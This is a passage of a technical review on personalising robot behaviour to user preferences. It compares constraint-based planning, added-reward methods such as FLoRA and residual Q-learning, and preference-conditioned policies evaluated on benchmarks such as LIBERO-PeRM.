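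A user's preferences may also change. Silver and colleagues tested this in the cooking simulation by shifting the preferred quantities and temperatures by up to 10% every 3,000 steps. Performance declined after each shift if the robot kept all its old data. Performance recovered quickly if the robot cleared its memory at each shift, and somewhat less steadily if the robot cleared it at regular intervals. A real robot would need to detect the change or have the user report it.

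*Dancing Between The Lines* (Raval, 2026) extends the system with a statistical model that separates lasting preferences from those that apply to only one session. The model also shares information between people and situations, which gave the robot a head start on recipes it hadn't seen. A case study with 16 people produced interpretable estimates of their preferences from limited data.

### A fridge that is too small for the preference

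*APRICOT* (Wang, Chin and colleagues, 2024) studies a robot that puts groceries in a fridge. The robot watches two demonstrations of how the user likes things arranged, and a language model proposes five preferences that would explain them. The system then asks the user yes-or-no questions to choose among the five, and looks for the arrangement that best fits the chosen preference without causing collisions.

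The system asks the question that should reduce its uncertainty most, and stops once one plan would do almost as well as the best available under every preference that is still likely. This means it doesn't always need to find the exact preference. For example, if the remaining preferences differ only in where drinks should go and there are no drinks to put away, another answer wouldn't change the plan.

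In 100 simulated tests, with a language model playing the user, Wang and colleagues' system inferred a suitable preference 58% of the time after an average of 2.15 questions. A version that asked no questions reached 35%. Two others that left the questioning to a language model reached 39% and 43%, though they asked more questions.

Wang and colleagues tested nine scenarios on a real robot, at three levels of difficulty. At the hardest level, the system found collision-free places for 96% of the objects and put 89% where the preference required. The 89% is measured against the preference that the system inferred, so it doesn't include errors in the inference. In one case, the system planned to put a pepper and a pineapple on the bottom shelf, found that they wouldn't both fit, and moved the pepper to the top shelf.

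*APRICOT* handles partial satisfaction better than a list of true-or-false constraints does, because it scores a plan by the percentage of objects in the right place. But it handles the collision constraint less well. A language model proposes the plan and revises it after feedback, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this can't guarantee a plan that meets the hard constraints. They suggest using the language model to guide a planner that searches all the possibilities. The solver in *Coloring Between the Lines* returns only solutions that meet every constraint it has, but engineers have to write those constraints first.

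### Who writes the constraints

Silver and colleagues acknowledge that this is a substantial burden on developers, and that safety and competence depend on how well they do it. Developers also have to design the personal constraints. The robot can learn the threshold for a blocked view, but only after an engineer has realised that people may care about their view and supplied a way to measure it. A user who dislikes the noise of the motors can't teach the robot that preference if no constraint covers noise.

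The most promising answer is to have a language model write the personal constraints. *Embodiment Meets Environment* (Wu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) does this for robots that help with feeding, cooking, grooming and bathing. Engineers still define the hard constraints in advance. The language model receives the task, the user's stated preferences and a description of the scene, and writes soft constraints in a fixed format. Each constraint specifies a part of the robot, an object or person, a quantity such as distance or speed, and a limit on that quantity.

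For someone eating in front of the television, the language model might generate a constraint that keeps the robot outside the region between the person and the screen by a margin of 0.1. This expresses the same preference about a blocked view, but the limit comes from the language model's general knowledge instead of the user's answers. It is available at the first meal but may not suit the person. A robot could combine the two methods by starting with the generated limit and adjusting it when the user complains.

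Wu and colleagues compared the generated constraints with those that three human annotators considered correct. Depending on the task, 86% to 91% of the generated constraints were valid, and the system generated 89% to 95% of those it should have. These figures assume a perfect description of the scene. The system is accurate enough to save engineers a lot of work, but roughly one constraint in ten was still missing or wrong.

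The controller also uses weights when the robot carries out the plan. At each moment, it chooses a movement close to the one specified by the skill. It may break a soft constraint by some amount, called the slack, and it minimises the squared change in movement plus the sum of the squared slacks. Every slack has the same weight. If an engineer measured a distance in centimetres instead of metres, its slack would be 100 times larger and its penalty 10,000 times larger, so the choice of units can determine which preference the robot violates.

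In simulated homes, Wu and colleagues' robot met all its constraints 96% of the time when feeding someone who was watching television, but only 66% of the time when bathing someone in bed. The robot's build also mattered, because one large arm was harder to keep out of the user's view, however clearly the constraint was worded. People who tried the real robots rated the feeding system significantly higher than a version without the constraints, but only five took part in each scenario, all aged between 20 and 26.

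Users could also write constraints themselves. *U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for planning holidays, meals and weddings in which people type rules in ordinary language and mark each one as hard or soft. In an earlier version, users set the strictness of each rule on a numerical slider, but they found it difficult to choose a value or predict its effect. In studies of the new version, the choice between hard and soft rules made the system more useful and satisfying without making it harder to use.

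The planning tasks didn't involve robots, but the difficulty with numbers and the risk of mistranslation probably apply to robots too. One rule required someone to give the cook a snack during cooking, but the system's formal version required only that the cook get a snack at some point. A planner could satisfy that version and still break the user's rule. Lee and colleagues reduce this risk by translating each formal rule back into ordinary language for the user to check.

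### Preferences that come in degrees

Some preferences rank plans rather than dividing them into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Silver and colleagues give the example of a user who wants the robot to move as fast as it safely can. A minimum speed would be a poor substitute, because the robot would have no reason to exceed it if the engineer set it too low, and there might be no solution if they set it too high.

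Silver and colleagues suggest treating such a preference as a cost that the planner minimises among the solutions that meet the constraints. This works well for a single preference, since the fastest safe plan doesn't depend on any weight. But they note that it is unclear how to combine several costs. A user who wants the robot to be both fast and quiet needs a trade-off between the two.

Martinez-Baselga, de Groot and colleagues (2025), in *Hey Robot! Personalizing Robot Navigation through Model Predictive Control*, use weighted costs but make collision avoidance a separate constraint. Their mobile robot repeatedly plans a short way ahead, minimising a weighted sum of costs for things like leaving the path, missing a target speed and turning sharply. When a user says "be faster", a language model raises the target speed and can change the weights, but it can't remove the collision constraint.

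Language models are unreliable at choosing weights directly, so Martinez-Baselga and colleagues ask the model to rate the importance of each cost from 0 to 10, then divide each rating by the average. Suppose the two costs for following the path are rated 10, and those for speed, acceleration and turning are rated 5. The average is 7, so the weights are about 1.43 and 0.71. If the user then asks for smoother movement and the model raises acceleration and turning to 8, their weights rise to about 0.98. But the average also rises, to 8.2, so the weights for following the path fall to about 1.22, even though the user said nothing about the path.

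Another option is to build the weights into the rule itself. *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles* (Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues, 2023) writes traffic rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must happen and when. Each drive gets a score for how well it satisfies the rules. Weights in the formula determine which parts count most, and the method searches for weights under which the drives a person preferred score higher than the ones they rejected. Engineers can then use the weighted formula to build a controller that still has to obey the rules.

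In a pilot study with simulated drives past a stop sign and a pedestrian crossing, Karagulle and colleagues found that this approach captured preferences about as well as existing methods and did notably better on safety. But finding the best weights is computationally difficult. *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (2025) extends the approach to rankings and demonstrations, with tests on a simple robot navigation task and on Formula 1 data.

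All of these methods still use weights for matters of degree. The constraints limit the damage from a bad weight, so a user who asks for more speed may get a jerky ride, but there won't be a collision if the constraints are correct.

### When no plan satisfies everything

A set of constraints may have no solution. The ketchup may run out, or the table may be too small for any arrangement that keeps the view clear. Silver and colleagues tested this in the cooking simulation by limiting the ingredients. The robot could always make some meal, but each time an ingredient was replenished, there was only a 50% chance of having enough to satisfy the user.

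| Method | Meals served | Preferences met |
|---|---|---|
| Replan without the personal constraints | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Don't replan | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| No personalisation | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The robot that didn't replan served a meal only 31% of the time. The 95% presumably refers to the meals it served, in which case about 29% of all attempts ended with a meal the user liked. That is only slightly more than the 21% for the robot that replanned, and the results varied considerably between runs. Replanning therefore seems to have reduced the number of satisfying meals only slightly, if at all, while ensuring that the user always got something to eat.

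This fallback is a form of strict priority, with the fixed constraints first and the personal ones second. But it drops all the personal constraints at once. If the ketchup ran out, a feeding robot using this fallback might also stop keeping the user's view clear, even though it still could. Silver and colleagues mention methods that remove as few constraints as possible. These would keep more of the preferences, but they treat all constraints as equally important, so they give the robot no basis for choosing between the sauce and the clear view if it has to drop one.

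Users can provide this information in advance. *A*-based Temporal Logic Path Planning with User Preferences on Relaxed Task Satisfaction* (2025) gives the example of a robot that has to collect bread and ice cream from a supermarket. The user sets a penalty of 5 for getting the bread from a bakery instead, 7 for getting the ice cream from the nearest shop, and 12 for leaving out the ice cream. If the supermarket has neither, the robot can get both elsewhere for a total penalty of 12, or get only the bread for 17. With a penalty of 6 for leaving out the ice cream, the total for bread alone would be 11, and the robot would skip the ice cream.

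These penalties are weights on the task itself as well as on how the robot does it. They matter only when the original request is impossible. But the user has to choose them before knowing what will go wrong, and Lee and colleagues' users struggled with such numbers. Silver and colleagues suggest a simpler alternative, in which the robot tells the user that it can't satisfy their preferences and offers a plan that ignores them. The user can then decide whether to accept that plan, for example a meal with the wrong sauce, or go without.

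## Adjusting a trained robot with an added reward

Engineers can't always write a task down as a goal or a list of constraints. If a robot has learned from thousands of comparisons to close a drawer or follow a person, the only description of the task may be in the parameters of a neural network. Marta and colleagues keep the reward in such cases and see the main danger as damage to what the robot has already learned.

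### Catastrophic reward forgetting

The obvious way to teach a trained reward model a new preference is to fine-tune it, which means training it further on new comparisons and letting every parameter change. Marta and colleagues tried this with a simulated arm that closes a drawer. They trained the reward model on 5,000 comparisons, then fine-tuned it on 200 more, in which a simulated user preferred the robot to close the drawer from the right.

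The fine-tuned model gave high rewards in only a narrow range of situations. A policy trained on it learned to avoid the left side of the drawer but failed to close it. For example, the robot might push the table from the right instead. Marta and colleagues call this catastrophic reward forgetting.

This happens because 200 comparisons cover only a small part of what the arm can do. They don't show what the reward should be elsewhere, but fine-tuning changes it there anyway because the same parameters determine the reward everywhere. If both runs in a comparison close the drawer, the choice between them can't restore what fine-tuning has overwritten about the value of closing it.

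One remedy is to mix the original comparisons with the new ones, but whoever adapts the robot may not have the original data.

### A small correction to a frozen reward

FLoRA, the method that Marta and colleagues propose, freezes the trained reward model and adds a correction to each hidden layer. A layer normally multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights, W. With the correction, its output is:

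Wx + cBAx

Only A and B change during training. In a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, W has 256 × 256 = 65,536 parameters. A reduces the 256 inputs to 16 numbers, and B expands those to 256 outputs, so together they have 2 × 16 × 256 = 8,192 parameters, an eighth as many. The method is called low-rank adaptation because the correction has a rank of only 16. B starts at zero, so the adapted model initially gives the same rewards as the original. The scale c is 1 in the main experiments.

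Freezing W limits how many independent ways the output can change, which makes it harder for the model to overfit to a few comparisons. The reward can still change, because the correction can cancel part of the original output. On a standard measure of the distance between two reward functions, the FLoRA reward for the drawer was 0.216 from the original, compared with 0.327 for plain fine-tuning.

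Others have used similar ideas. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) builds on a prior reward when learning from comparisons, and the method worked even when that prior was noisy or had the opposite meaning. *ResMerge* (2026) protects a policy instead of a reward, by freezing the pretrained policy and training a low-rank addition on each new task.

### A robot dog and a drawer

Marta and colleagues tested FLoRA on Spot, a four-legged robot that had learned in simulation to follow a person from any direction. The new preference was to follow on one particular side. After 100 comparisons and further training in simulation, they ran each policy on the real robot, with the person standing in 20 different positions. A run succeeded if the robot came within half a metre of its target position. They recorded a near-collision when Spot's built-in collision avoidance activated. SURF, one of the methods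 they compared, creates extra training data by labelling comparisons for which the reward model's predictions are already confident.

| Measure | FLoRA | SURF | Plain fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 65% | 75% | 10% |
| Runs with a near-collision | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| Average final distance from target (m) | 0.59 | 1.13 | 0.61 |

SURF succeeded in two more runs than FLoRA, too few to show a real difference, but it had eight near-collisions to FLoRA's two. Plain fine-tuning succeeded in only 10% of runs, compared with 65% for FLoRA, but its average distance from the target was almost the same. Its 18 failed runs must therefore have ended less than 0.7 metres from the target on average. Many probably ended just outside the half-metre cutoff for success, so the gap in success rates depends heavily on that cutoff. The experiment also did not separately measure how well the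 robot kept to the preferred side.

The drawer simulation measured the task and the preference separately. The preference score is a penalty for having the arm on the left, so zero is best.

| New comparisons | Method | Task reward | Preference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | FLoRA | 3,576 | −94 |
| 200 | SURF | 3,506 | −126 |
| 200 | Old and new comparisons mixed | 2,432 | −29 |
| 200 | Plain fine-tuning | 2,971 | −18 |
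| 400 | FLoRA | 4,622 | −3.9 |
| 400 | SURF | 4,203 | −1.0 |
| 400 | Old and new comparisons mixed | 3,663 | −3.0 |
| 400 | Plain fine-tuning | 3,412 | −10.7 |

With 200 comparisons, FLoRA had the highest task reward but followed the preference much less well than plain fine-tuning, so there was still a trade-off. Its advantage in task reward is uncertain, because the standard deviation across the five training runs was about 900 for both methods. With 400 comparisons, FLoRA beat plain fine-tuning on both task reward and preference. A good preference score can be misleading, because an arm that stays away from the drawer can easily avoid the left side.

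Marta and colleagues also had a real arm try to close a drawer, this time with a preference for moving slowly. FLoRA pushed the drawer 2.6 cm on average, SURF 1.4 cm and plain fine-tuning 0.05 cm. FLoRA also moved the slowest, as requested. But no method closed the drawer completely, because the real spring behaved differently from the simulated one.

All of these comparisons were synthetic. In simulation, a program answered the questions by adding the preference reward to the original reward and choosing the run with the higher total, and it made errors about 10% of the time. Its answers therefore reflected a weighting of the task against the preference, which a real user's answers might not reveal. For the real robots, Marta and colleagues noticed no difference when they answered the questions themselves, but they didn't test the method with outside users.

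The scale c is also a weight. When Marta and colleagues varied it between 0 and 1 for a simulated running robot, higher values improved the preference score and lowered the task reward. They present this as an advantage because one number controls the balance.

### When nobody knows the old reward

FLoRA needs the original reward model. A robot that learned by imitating demonstrations may never have had one, and a manufacturer may supply a policy without the reward behind it. Residual Q-learning, which Chenran Li and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs only the old policy. It looks for a new policy that maximises:

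ωr + r′

Here r is the old reward, r′ is the added reward, and ω is the weight on r. This is an ordinary weighted sum, except that nobody has to know r.

The method assumes that the old policy has maximum entropy, which means that it earns a high reward while keeping its actions as varied as possible. Such a policy chooses better actions exponentially more often:

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) / τ) / Z(s)

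The left side is the probability of action a in state s. Q(s, a) is the predicted value of taking that action, including its later effects. The temperature τ determines how random the policy is, and Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. If we take logarithms and write V(s) for τ log Z(s), which is the value of the state, we get:

τ log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, s₂. Therefore, on average:

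τ log π(a | s) = r(s, a) + γV(s₂) − V(s)

When we add this up over a whole run, discounting later steps as usual, each state's value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Everything cancels except the value of the starting state, which the robot can't change. The total of τ log π therefore ranks behaviours in the same order as the total of the old reward, and the robot can maximise this instead:

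ω′ log π(a | s) + r′(s, a)

The new weight ω′ equals ωτ. It determines how closely the robot keeps to its old policy.

Suppose a robot can deliver a screwdriver in three ways, each a single action, and a user adds a reward of 2 for presenting the handle first. The probabilities below are invented.

| Delivery | Old probability | Log of probability | Score if ω′ = 0.1 | Score if ω′ = 1 | Score if ω′ = 2 |
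|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over blade first | 80% | −0.22 | −0.02 | −0.22 | −0.45 |
| Hand over handle first | 19.9% | −1.61 | 1.84 | 0.39 | −1.23 |
| Toss handle first | 0.1% | −6.91 | 1.31 | −4.91 | −11.82 |

With ω′ at 1, the robot hands over the screwdriver handle first. Tossing it earns the same added reward but scores far lower, because the old policy almost never did it. With ω′ at 2, the robot delivers the screwdriver blade first despite the preference. With ω′ at 0.1, it still chooses the careful handle-first delivery, but tossing now scores higher than handing it over blade first. The user never had to describe what was wrong with tossing, but the choice of weight still affects the result.

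### The reward hidden in a penalty for drifting

Many fine-tuning methods penalise a new policy for drifting away from the old one, usually as a safeguard. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Policy Gradient*, show that this penalty also works as a reward for the old task. With a penalty of strength β, the policy maximises:

r′ + β log π(old) − β log π(new)

The last term encourages varied behaviour, and the middle term replaces the old reward. If β equals the temperature of the old policy, the penalty is equivalent to adding the old reward to the new one with equal weight. Wang and colleagues suggest setting the two terms separately, because real policies rarely meet the assumptions exactly.

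They tested this on a simulated four-legged robot that had learned to walk forward. The added reward was for moving sideways.

| Policy | Original task reward | Added reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4,581 | 294 | 4,875 |
| Customised from the old policy | 1,341 | 4,227 | 5,568 |
| Trained with both rewards known | 3,543 | 2,642 | 6,185 |

The total reward rose, which is an improvement by the method's own measure, but the robot lost 71% of its original task reward. A policy trained with both rewards known kept more than twice as much of the task reward and still achieved a higher total, so the old policy's log-probability was a poor substitute for the old reward here.

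Adjusting a hopping robot's policy gave a worse result than leaving it alone. The task reward fell from 3,689 to 2,952, while the added reward for height rose only from 1,444 to 1,450. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a large mismatch between the old policy and the method's assumptions.

### Keeping a racing driver off the grass

A robot can also combine the old policy with an added reward while it is running, without training the policy further. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) did this in *Residual-MPPI* with GT Sophy 1.0, an AI driver that had beaten the best human players of the racing game *Gran Turismo Sport*. GT Sophy often cut across the grass at the edge of the track, which would be dangerous in a real car, so they added a penalty for leaving the track.

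At each moment, their planner starts with the actions the old policy would take over the next 15 steps and creates 500 random variations. It uses a learned model of the car to predict where each variation would lead, and scores each variation by the added reward plus ω′ times the old policy's log-probability. It then combines the best variations, carries out the first action and starts again.

| Driver | Lap time (s) | Steps off the track per lap |
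|---|---|---|
| GT Sophy 1.0 | 117.8 | 93.1 |
| With the planner | 123.3 | 9.0 |
| With the planner and an updated car model | 122.9 | 4.4 |
| Retrained by residual Q-learning | 130.0 | 0.9 |

The planner with the updated model added about 5 seconds to a lap and removed 95% of the off-track steps. It needed about 2,100 laps of data, all of it for the model of the car. Retraining the policy took over 80,000 laps and made it drive more cautiously than necessary.

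When Wang and colleagues removed the log-probability from the score, the car couldn't finish a lap. A penalty for leaving the track doesn't reward driving, since a stationary car also avoids the penalty. As with the drawer, following the preference replaced doing the task.

The log-probability also helped the planner account for effects beyond its 15-step horizon. The old policy had learned which actions work well over a whole lap, so its probabilities contain some of that information. A version that used the task reward directly couldn't account for those later effects and left the track at the first corner.

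### Learning the added reward from interventions

In these experiments, the researchers wrote the added reward themselves. *MEREQ* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2024) instead infers it from a person who watches the robot and takes control when it does something they don't like. The method treats the person's reward as the robot's old reward, which is unknown, plus a weighted sum of a few features, and learns only those weights. If the person and the robot already agree about speed, for instance, the system doesn't have to learn how much speed matters.

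The robot first works under supervision, and the system records which parts of each run the person controlled. It compares the features of those parts with the features the current policy produces in simulation, adjusts the weights to reduce the difference, and then updates the policy by residual Q-learning. The cycle repeats until the person is in control for less than a set share of the time. The system can also treat the early part of each uninterrupted stretch as acceptable behaviour, since the person saw no need to step in.

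In one test, a real robot arm pushed a wine bottle across a table, and the person had to intervene if the arm didn't aim for the bottom of the bottle. In the other, a simulated car drove on a motorway, and the person tried to keep it in the right-hand lane. The table shows how many time steps of human control each method needed before the person was in control less than 5% of the time.

| Method | Bottle | Motorway |
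|---|---|---|
| Infer only the added reward | 423 | 654 |
| Infer the whole reward, starting from the old policy | 564 | 1,270 |
| Infer the whole reward, starting from a random policy | 879 | 2,482 |

Inferring only the added reward reduced human effort by a quarter in the bottle task and about half in the motorway task, but Chen and colleagues ran only three trials per method. They also chose the relevant features in advance and told the person what to prefer. The preference in the bottle task wasn't purely a matter of taste, because pushing too high could knock the bottle over. As with *FlowPRO*, the system can't distinguish corrections that rescue the task from those that improve how the robot does it.

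*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) uses an even simpler signal, an emergency stop. The added reward is −1 when a supervisor stops the robot and 0 otherwise. In one simulation, the supervisor stopped a lunar lander if it descended too fast near the ground. A lander trained only to avoid stops learned to stay away from the ground. When the objective also included the old policy's log-probability, the lander learned to land. The supervisors in these tests were programs, so it is unclear how well this would work with people.

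### Choosing how closely to follow the old policy

All these methods still put a weight on the task, but I think it is usually easier to set than one on a handwritten task reward. A designer can start with a high value, at which the robot behaves much as it did before, and lower it until the preference has enough effect. With a planner like the one for the racing car, this doesn't require training a new policy for each value. The log-probability also penalises actions that are unusual for the situation, so the designer doesn't have to list every possible mistake and choose a penalty for it.

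Pronovost and colleagues found that a weight within a factor of ten of the best value seemed to be enough. Their theory helps explain why. As the weight approaches zero, the method picks, from the policies that cause the fewest stops, the one closest to the old policy. The new requirement therefore has strict priority, and the old behaviour serves only as a tie-breaker. This works well if the robot can avoid every stop and still do the task. But when the added reward is for moving sideways, the robot can always earn more by moving sideways more, so the weight determines how much forward progress it gives up.

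The weight ω′ isn't intuitive. Wang and colleagues used values from 0.0000001 to 3 across five tasks. Some of this range reflects the scale of the added reward, which for the racing car included a factor of a million. A user couldn't be expected to choose such a number, and a designer would need to test how often the robot still succeeds at each value. The designer could then use the lowest weight that meets a minimum success rate, but someone has to choose that minimum, as in constrained reinforcement learning.

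### Faults and habits in the old policy

Keeping close to the old policy preserves its faults as well as its skills. If a robot often drops screwdrivers, the old policy's log-probability will be high for the grips that cause the drops. Wang and colleagues warn that a poorly trained policy can lead their planner to choose bad actions, although the planner handled a moderate problem in their tests. On softer tyres, GT Sophy's off-track steps rose to about 132 per lap, but the planner with an updated model kept them to about 4.

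Pronovost and colleagues built a case where the old policy was no help. They trained it only to avoid emergency stops, so it contained no other information about the task. The old policy succeeded nearly half the time, and their method didn't meaningfully change that rate.

A preference that differs greatly from the old behaviour is harder to deal with, because an action's log-probability can be low whether it breaks a habit or a requirement. Suppose the screwdriver robot had learned from people who almost always passed tools blade first, so that the old probability of a careful handle-first delivery was 0.1%, the same as for tossing. The two actions would then have the same log-probability and added reward, so they would tie at every value of ω′. The planner might not even evaluate the careful delivery, since it searches only near the actions that the old policy suggests.

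FLoRA has a similar limit. Marta and colleagues acknowledge that a low-rank correction, even at a high rank, may not be enough if the reward model has to change substantially, and that the best rank may depend on the task. An added reward is therefore most suitable for preferences that the robot already satisfies some of the time. For preferences further from its current behaviour, the robot probably needs new demonstrations or more training on the task itself.

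## Giving the preference to the robot as an instruction

If a robot needs new demonstrations to learn a preference, the demonstrations can show the same task done in several ways, each with a label saying how it was done. A policy trained on them takes the preference as an input, alongside the task and the camera images. For the screwdriver, half the demonstrations might have the label "handle first" and half "blade first", and the user would pick a label when asking for the tool. Training adjusts the policy until it reproduces what the demonstrator did, given the images, the task and the label.

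With this approach, the robot doesn't weigh one reward against another at run time. The balance between task success and preference depends on the training data. If one in ten handle-first demonstrations ended with a dropped screwdriver, the policy would learn to imitate the drops, and the robot would be less reliable when asked for the handle. If there were very few handle-first demonstrations, the policy might learn to ignore the label.

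### A benchmark with 312 tasks

The most detailed test of this approach is *LIBERO-PeRM*, the benchmark by Li and colleagues. Of its 37 preferences, eight concern motion, such as speeding up or keeping away from the stove. Fourteen concern skill, such as picking up a mug by its handle or pushing an object instead of lifting it. The other 15 are user profiles, such as liking dairy products or keeping food in the upper drawer, and they affect which object or place the robot should choose.

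Each of the 312 tasks combines a scene and a goal with zero, one or two preferences. The policy receives the instruction after the word "Task" and the user's wish after the word "Preference". Software generated most of the roughly 40,800 demonstrations. A person demonstrated each skill once, a motion planner produced variations from random starting positions, and a model that processes images and text adapted the scenes and plans to each preference.

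Each run gets a label of 0, 1/4, 3/4 or 1 for how well it meets the preference. The satisfaction score is the average of these labels, with any run that fails the task counted as 0. As with the joint probability of success and satisfaction, the robot gets no credit for meeting the preference if it fails the task, which avoids the problem with the drawer-closing arm.

Li and colleagues included only preferences that people can put into words and a program can score. That excludes preferences that change over time or that a robot would have to infer from a user's past behaviour. In a survey, 15 people gave the chosen preferences an average of 8.35 out of 10 for plausibility. However, all the robot tests were in simulation, so no user lived with a robot that followed these preferences.

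### Before and after preference training

Without preference training, π0.5 completed 97.5% of the tasks with motion preferences, but its satisfaction score was 24.4%. For both motion and skill preferences, its satisfaction score was exactly a quarter of its success rate. This would happen if every successful run had received the label 1/4, so π0.5 may never have properly followed a motion or skill preference.

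Li and colleagues then fine-tuned π0.5 in three ways, using a low-rank correction like FLoRA's but applied to the policy. They trained one version only on tasks with preferences, another on ordinary tasks first and preferences afterwards, and the last on a mixture of both. The table shows task success for ordinary tasks and satisfaction scores for those with preferences, all in per cent.

| Training | Ordinary tasks | Motion | Skill | User profile | Preference implied by context |
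|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 97.6 | 24.4 | 25.0 | 19.1 | – |
| Preferences only | – | 85.4 | 76.7 | 85.2 | 42.6 |
| Ordinary tasks, then preferences | 52.3 | 67.4 | 72.1 | 81.0 | 68.3 |
| Mixture | 91.0 | 66.1 | 89.3 | 91.3 | 70.1 |

Fine-tuning taught the policy to follow preferences. Before fine-tuning, the robot usually completed the task in the wrong manner. After training on preferences alone, the robot usually got the manner right when it completed the task, but its success rate on tasks with skill preferences fell from 100% to 79%.

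Whether this is an improvement depends on s, which is how much the user values a success that doesn't satisfy the preference, on a scale from 0 to 1. If π0.5 never satisfied a skill preference before fine-tuning, a user with an s above about 0.78 would have been better off with the original policy.

Training on ordinary tasks first and preferences afterwards left only 52% success on ordinary tasks. This resembles the forgetting that Marta and colleagues found in reward models. Training on a mixture of the two kept success on ordinary tasks at 91%, but its satisfaction score for motion preferences was 66%, compared with 85% for training on preferences alone. This may be because the ordinary demonstrations show similar tasks at a normal speed and along a normal path, which pulls the policy back towards that speed and path.

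The share of ordinary demonstrations therefore has some of the same effect as a weight on the task. A designer has to choose it before training and can't adjust it for one user later without retraining. Li and colleagues also trained one model per method and evaluated it ten times, so we don't know how much the results would change if they trained the models again.

The last column of the table covers preferences that the user only implies. For example, the user might ask for a mug and mention that it has just come out of the microwave, so the robot should pick it up by the handle. Training on preferences alone worked poorly here. Training on the mixture worked much better, although the robot still failed in almost a third of cases on average.

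### New layouts and new combinations

A household robot will often have to follow a familiar preference in a room it hasn't seen. When Li and colleagues changed the layout but kept the same tasks and preferences, the success rate of the policy trained on preferences alone fell from 85% to 37%, and its satisfaction score fell from 82% to 28%.

The policy learned preferences better from 2,250 demonstrations spread over five layouts than from the same number spread over two. Adding examples of the same tasks without a preference also helped, probably because the policy could learn from them which parts of the behaviour depended on the preference and which on the scene. But performance stayed low when both the task and the layout were new.

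The policy also had difficulty combining preferences. After learning two preferences separately, it completed the task and satisfied both in 25% of trials. In the reverse test, the policy had learned one preference both alone and together with a second. When given only the second, it completed the task in 37.5% of trials but never satisfied the preference. It seems to have learned the pair as a single way of doing the task.

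### When the task and the preference conflict

In the most revealing test, the task and the preference were incompatible. For example, an instruction to put food in the bottom drawer would conflict with a preference in the user's profile for keeping food in the upper one. Li and colleagues trained the policy on the task and the incompatible preference separately, then gave it both at once. It completed the task in 33% of trials, followed the preference in 29% and did neither in 38%.

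The benchmark's scoring rule gives priority to the task, but the prompt only labels the two requests without specifying which matters more. The training data also didn't show what to do when they conflict. The outcome was therefore split almost evenly between task and preference. Strict priority would have consistently favoured the task, and even a badly chosen weight would have made the robot's choice easier to predict.

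The 38% is harder to interpret because the same policy failed in half of its trials without a conflict. Li and colleagues conclude that conflicts often cause the robot to fail altogether, but some of these failures would probably have happened anyway.

The policy also performed poorly when given two preferences that contradicted each other, as "speed up" and "slow down" would. Neither preference clearly dominated, and task success fell from 73% to 66%. Satisfaction fell from 63% to 48%, even though the robot only had to satisfy one of the two.

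A designer could add demonstrations in which the robot always puts the task ahead of the preference, but these demonstrations would have to cover enough kinds of conflict for the policy to learn the general rule. It may be simpler to check for conflicts before the policy acts and ask the user what to do. The benchmark doesn't test whether a policy can detect a conflict or asks when it should.

### Keeping the preference when the task changes

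Labelling every demonstration of every new task would take a lot of work. *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation* (Hong, Peng et al., 2026) reduces this work by training a policy to recognise preferences as well as follow them. The policy first trains on labelled demonstrations of several tasks. For a new task, a frozen copy of the policy receives a few images from each unlabelled demonstration and answers a question about them, such as whether the robot grasped the object low or high. The policy then trains on the new demonstrations with these answers as labels.

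The table shows simulation results, as percentages, for two of the preferences. One is for placing an object in the centre or the corner of a tray or plate, and the other is for grasping it low or high. All the policies started from the same model.

| Training on the new task | Success, placement | Success, grasp | Preference followed, placement | Preference followed, grasp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
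| None | 67 | 85 | 80 | 88 |
| Without labels | 69 | 95 | 52 | 50 |
| With the model's own labels | 86 | 95 | 83 | 90 |
| With correct labels | 84 | 98 | 98 | 96 |

Each preference has only two options, so a policy that ignored the request would get about 50% right. Training without labels therefore removed almost all control over the preference, even though the new demonstrations contained both options. Training with the model's own labels preserved that control and, in the placement task, also improved task success considerably.

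Across five preferences in simulation, the method raised preference following from 59.4% with ordinary fine-tuning to 83.8%, at about the same task success. On a real arm, it raised the number of trials that followed the preference from 21 to 37 out of 40. These trials included a transfer from air hockey to billiards, where the user could ask for a direct shot or one off the cushion.

When Hong and colleagues combined two preferences, the robot completed the task and satisfied both in 89% of runs. This is far higher than the 25% in *LIBERO-PeRM*, but here the training data included every combination, so the policy didn't have to combine preferences it had learned separately. The method also can't add a preference outside its fixed vocabulary or a behaviour absent from the demonstrations.

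### Choosing how much

A label such as "gentle" covers a range of behaviour, and a user may want something between two labels. *TacStyle* addresses this by keeping the style separate from the task. During training, an encoder compresses each demonstration into one number, and the policy learns to reproduce the demonstrated actions from this number and the robot's recent observations.

Training also pushes the numbers to satisfy this relation for every pair of demonstrations:

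|z₁ − z₂| = β × d

Here z₁ and z₂ are the style numbers, d is the average difference between the two trajectories, and β is a learned constant. If one pair of wipes differs twice as much as another, its style numbers should be twice as far apart. This even spacing helps the language model pick a number that suits the user's request when it has descriptions of only the two ends of the scale.

In simulation, the robot learned to wipe a table from 30 demonstrations at five heights, where a lower height meant more pressure. A real arm learned to help a person fold a T-shirt from 15 demonstrations at three levels of tightness. The tests covered seven wiping styles and five folding styles, including some that weren't in the demonstrations.

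*TacStyle* came closest to the requested styles in both tasks. Policies that took the words directly as input did about as well only when the demonstrations of every style had labels. With labels for just the two extremes, which is all that *TacStyle* needs, they did worst. When asked repeatedly to fold a bit more loosely or a bit more tightly, they also settled on similar folds either way, while *TacStyle* kept moving in the requested direction.

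The language model's instructions define a slight change as about 10% to 20% of the range, and a large one as 30% to 40%. The user didn't choose these numbers, just as they didn't choose the 10 cm in the preference function for the blue box. That should cause less trouble here, since the user can ask for a bit more. However, another language model wrote all the requests, so the tests don't show how well the system understands real people. The error measure compared only the position of the robot's hand with the target, so it doesn't show how often the robot completed the task. The system also can't represent a request to wipe "firmly but slowly", because it has only one number for style.

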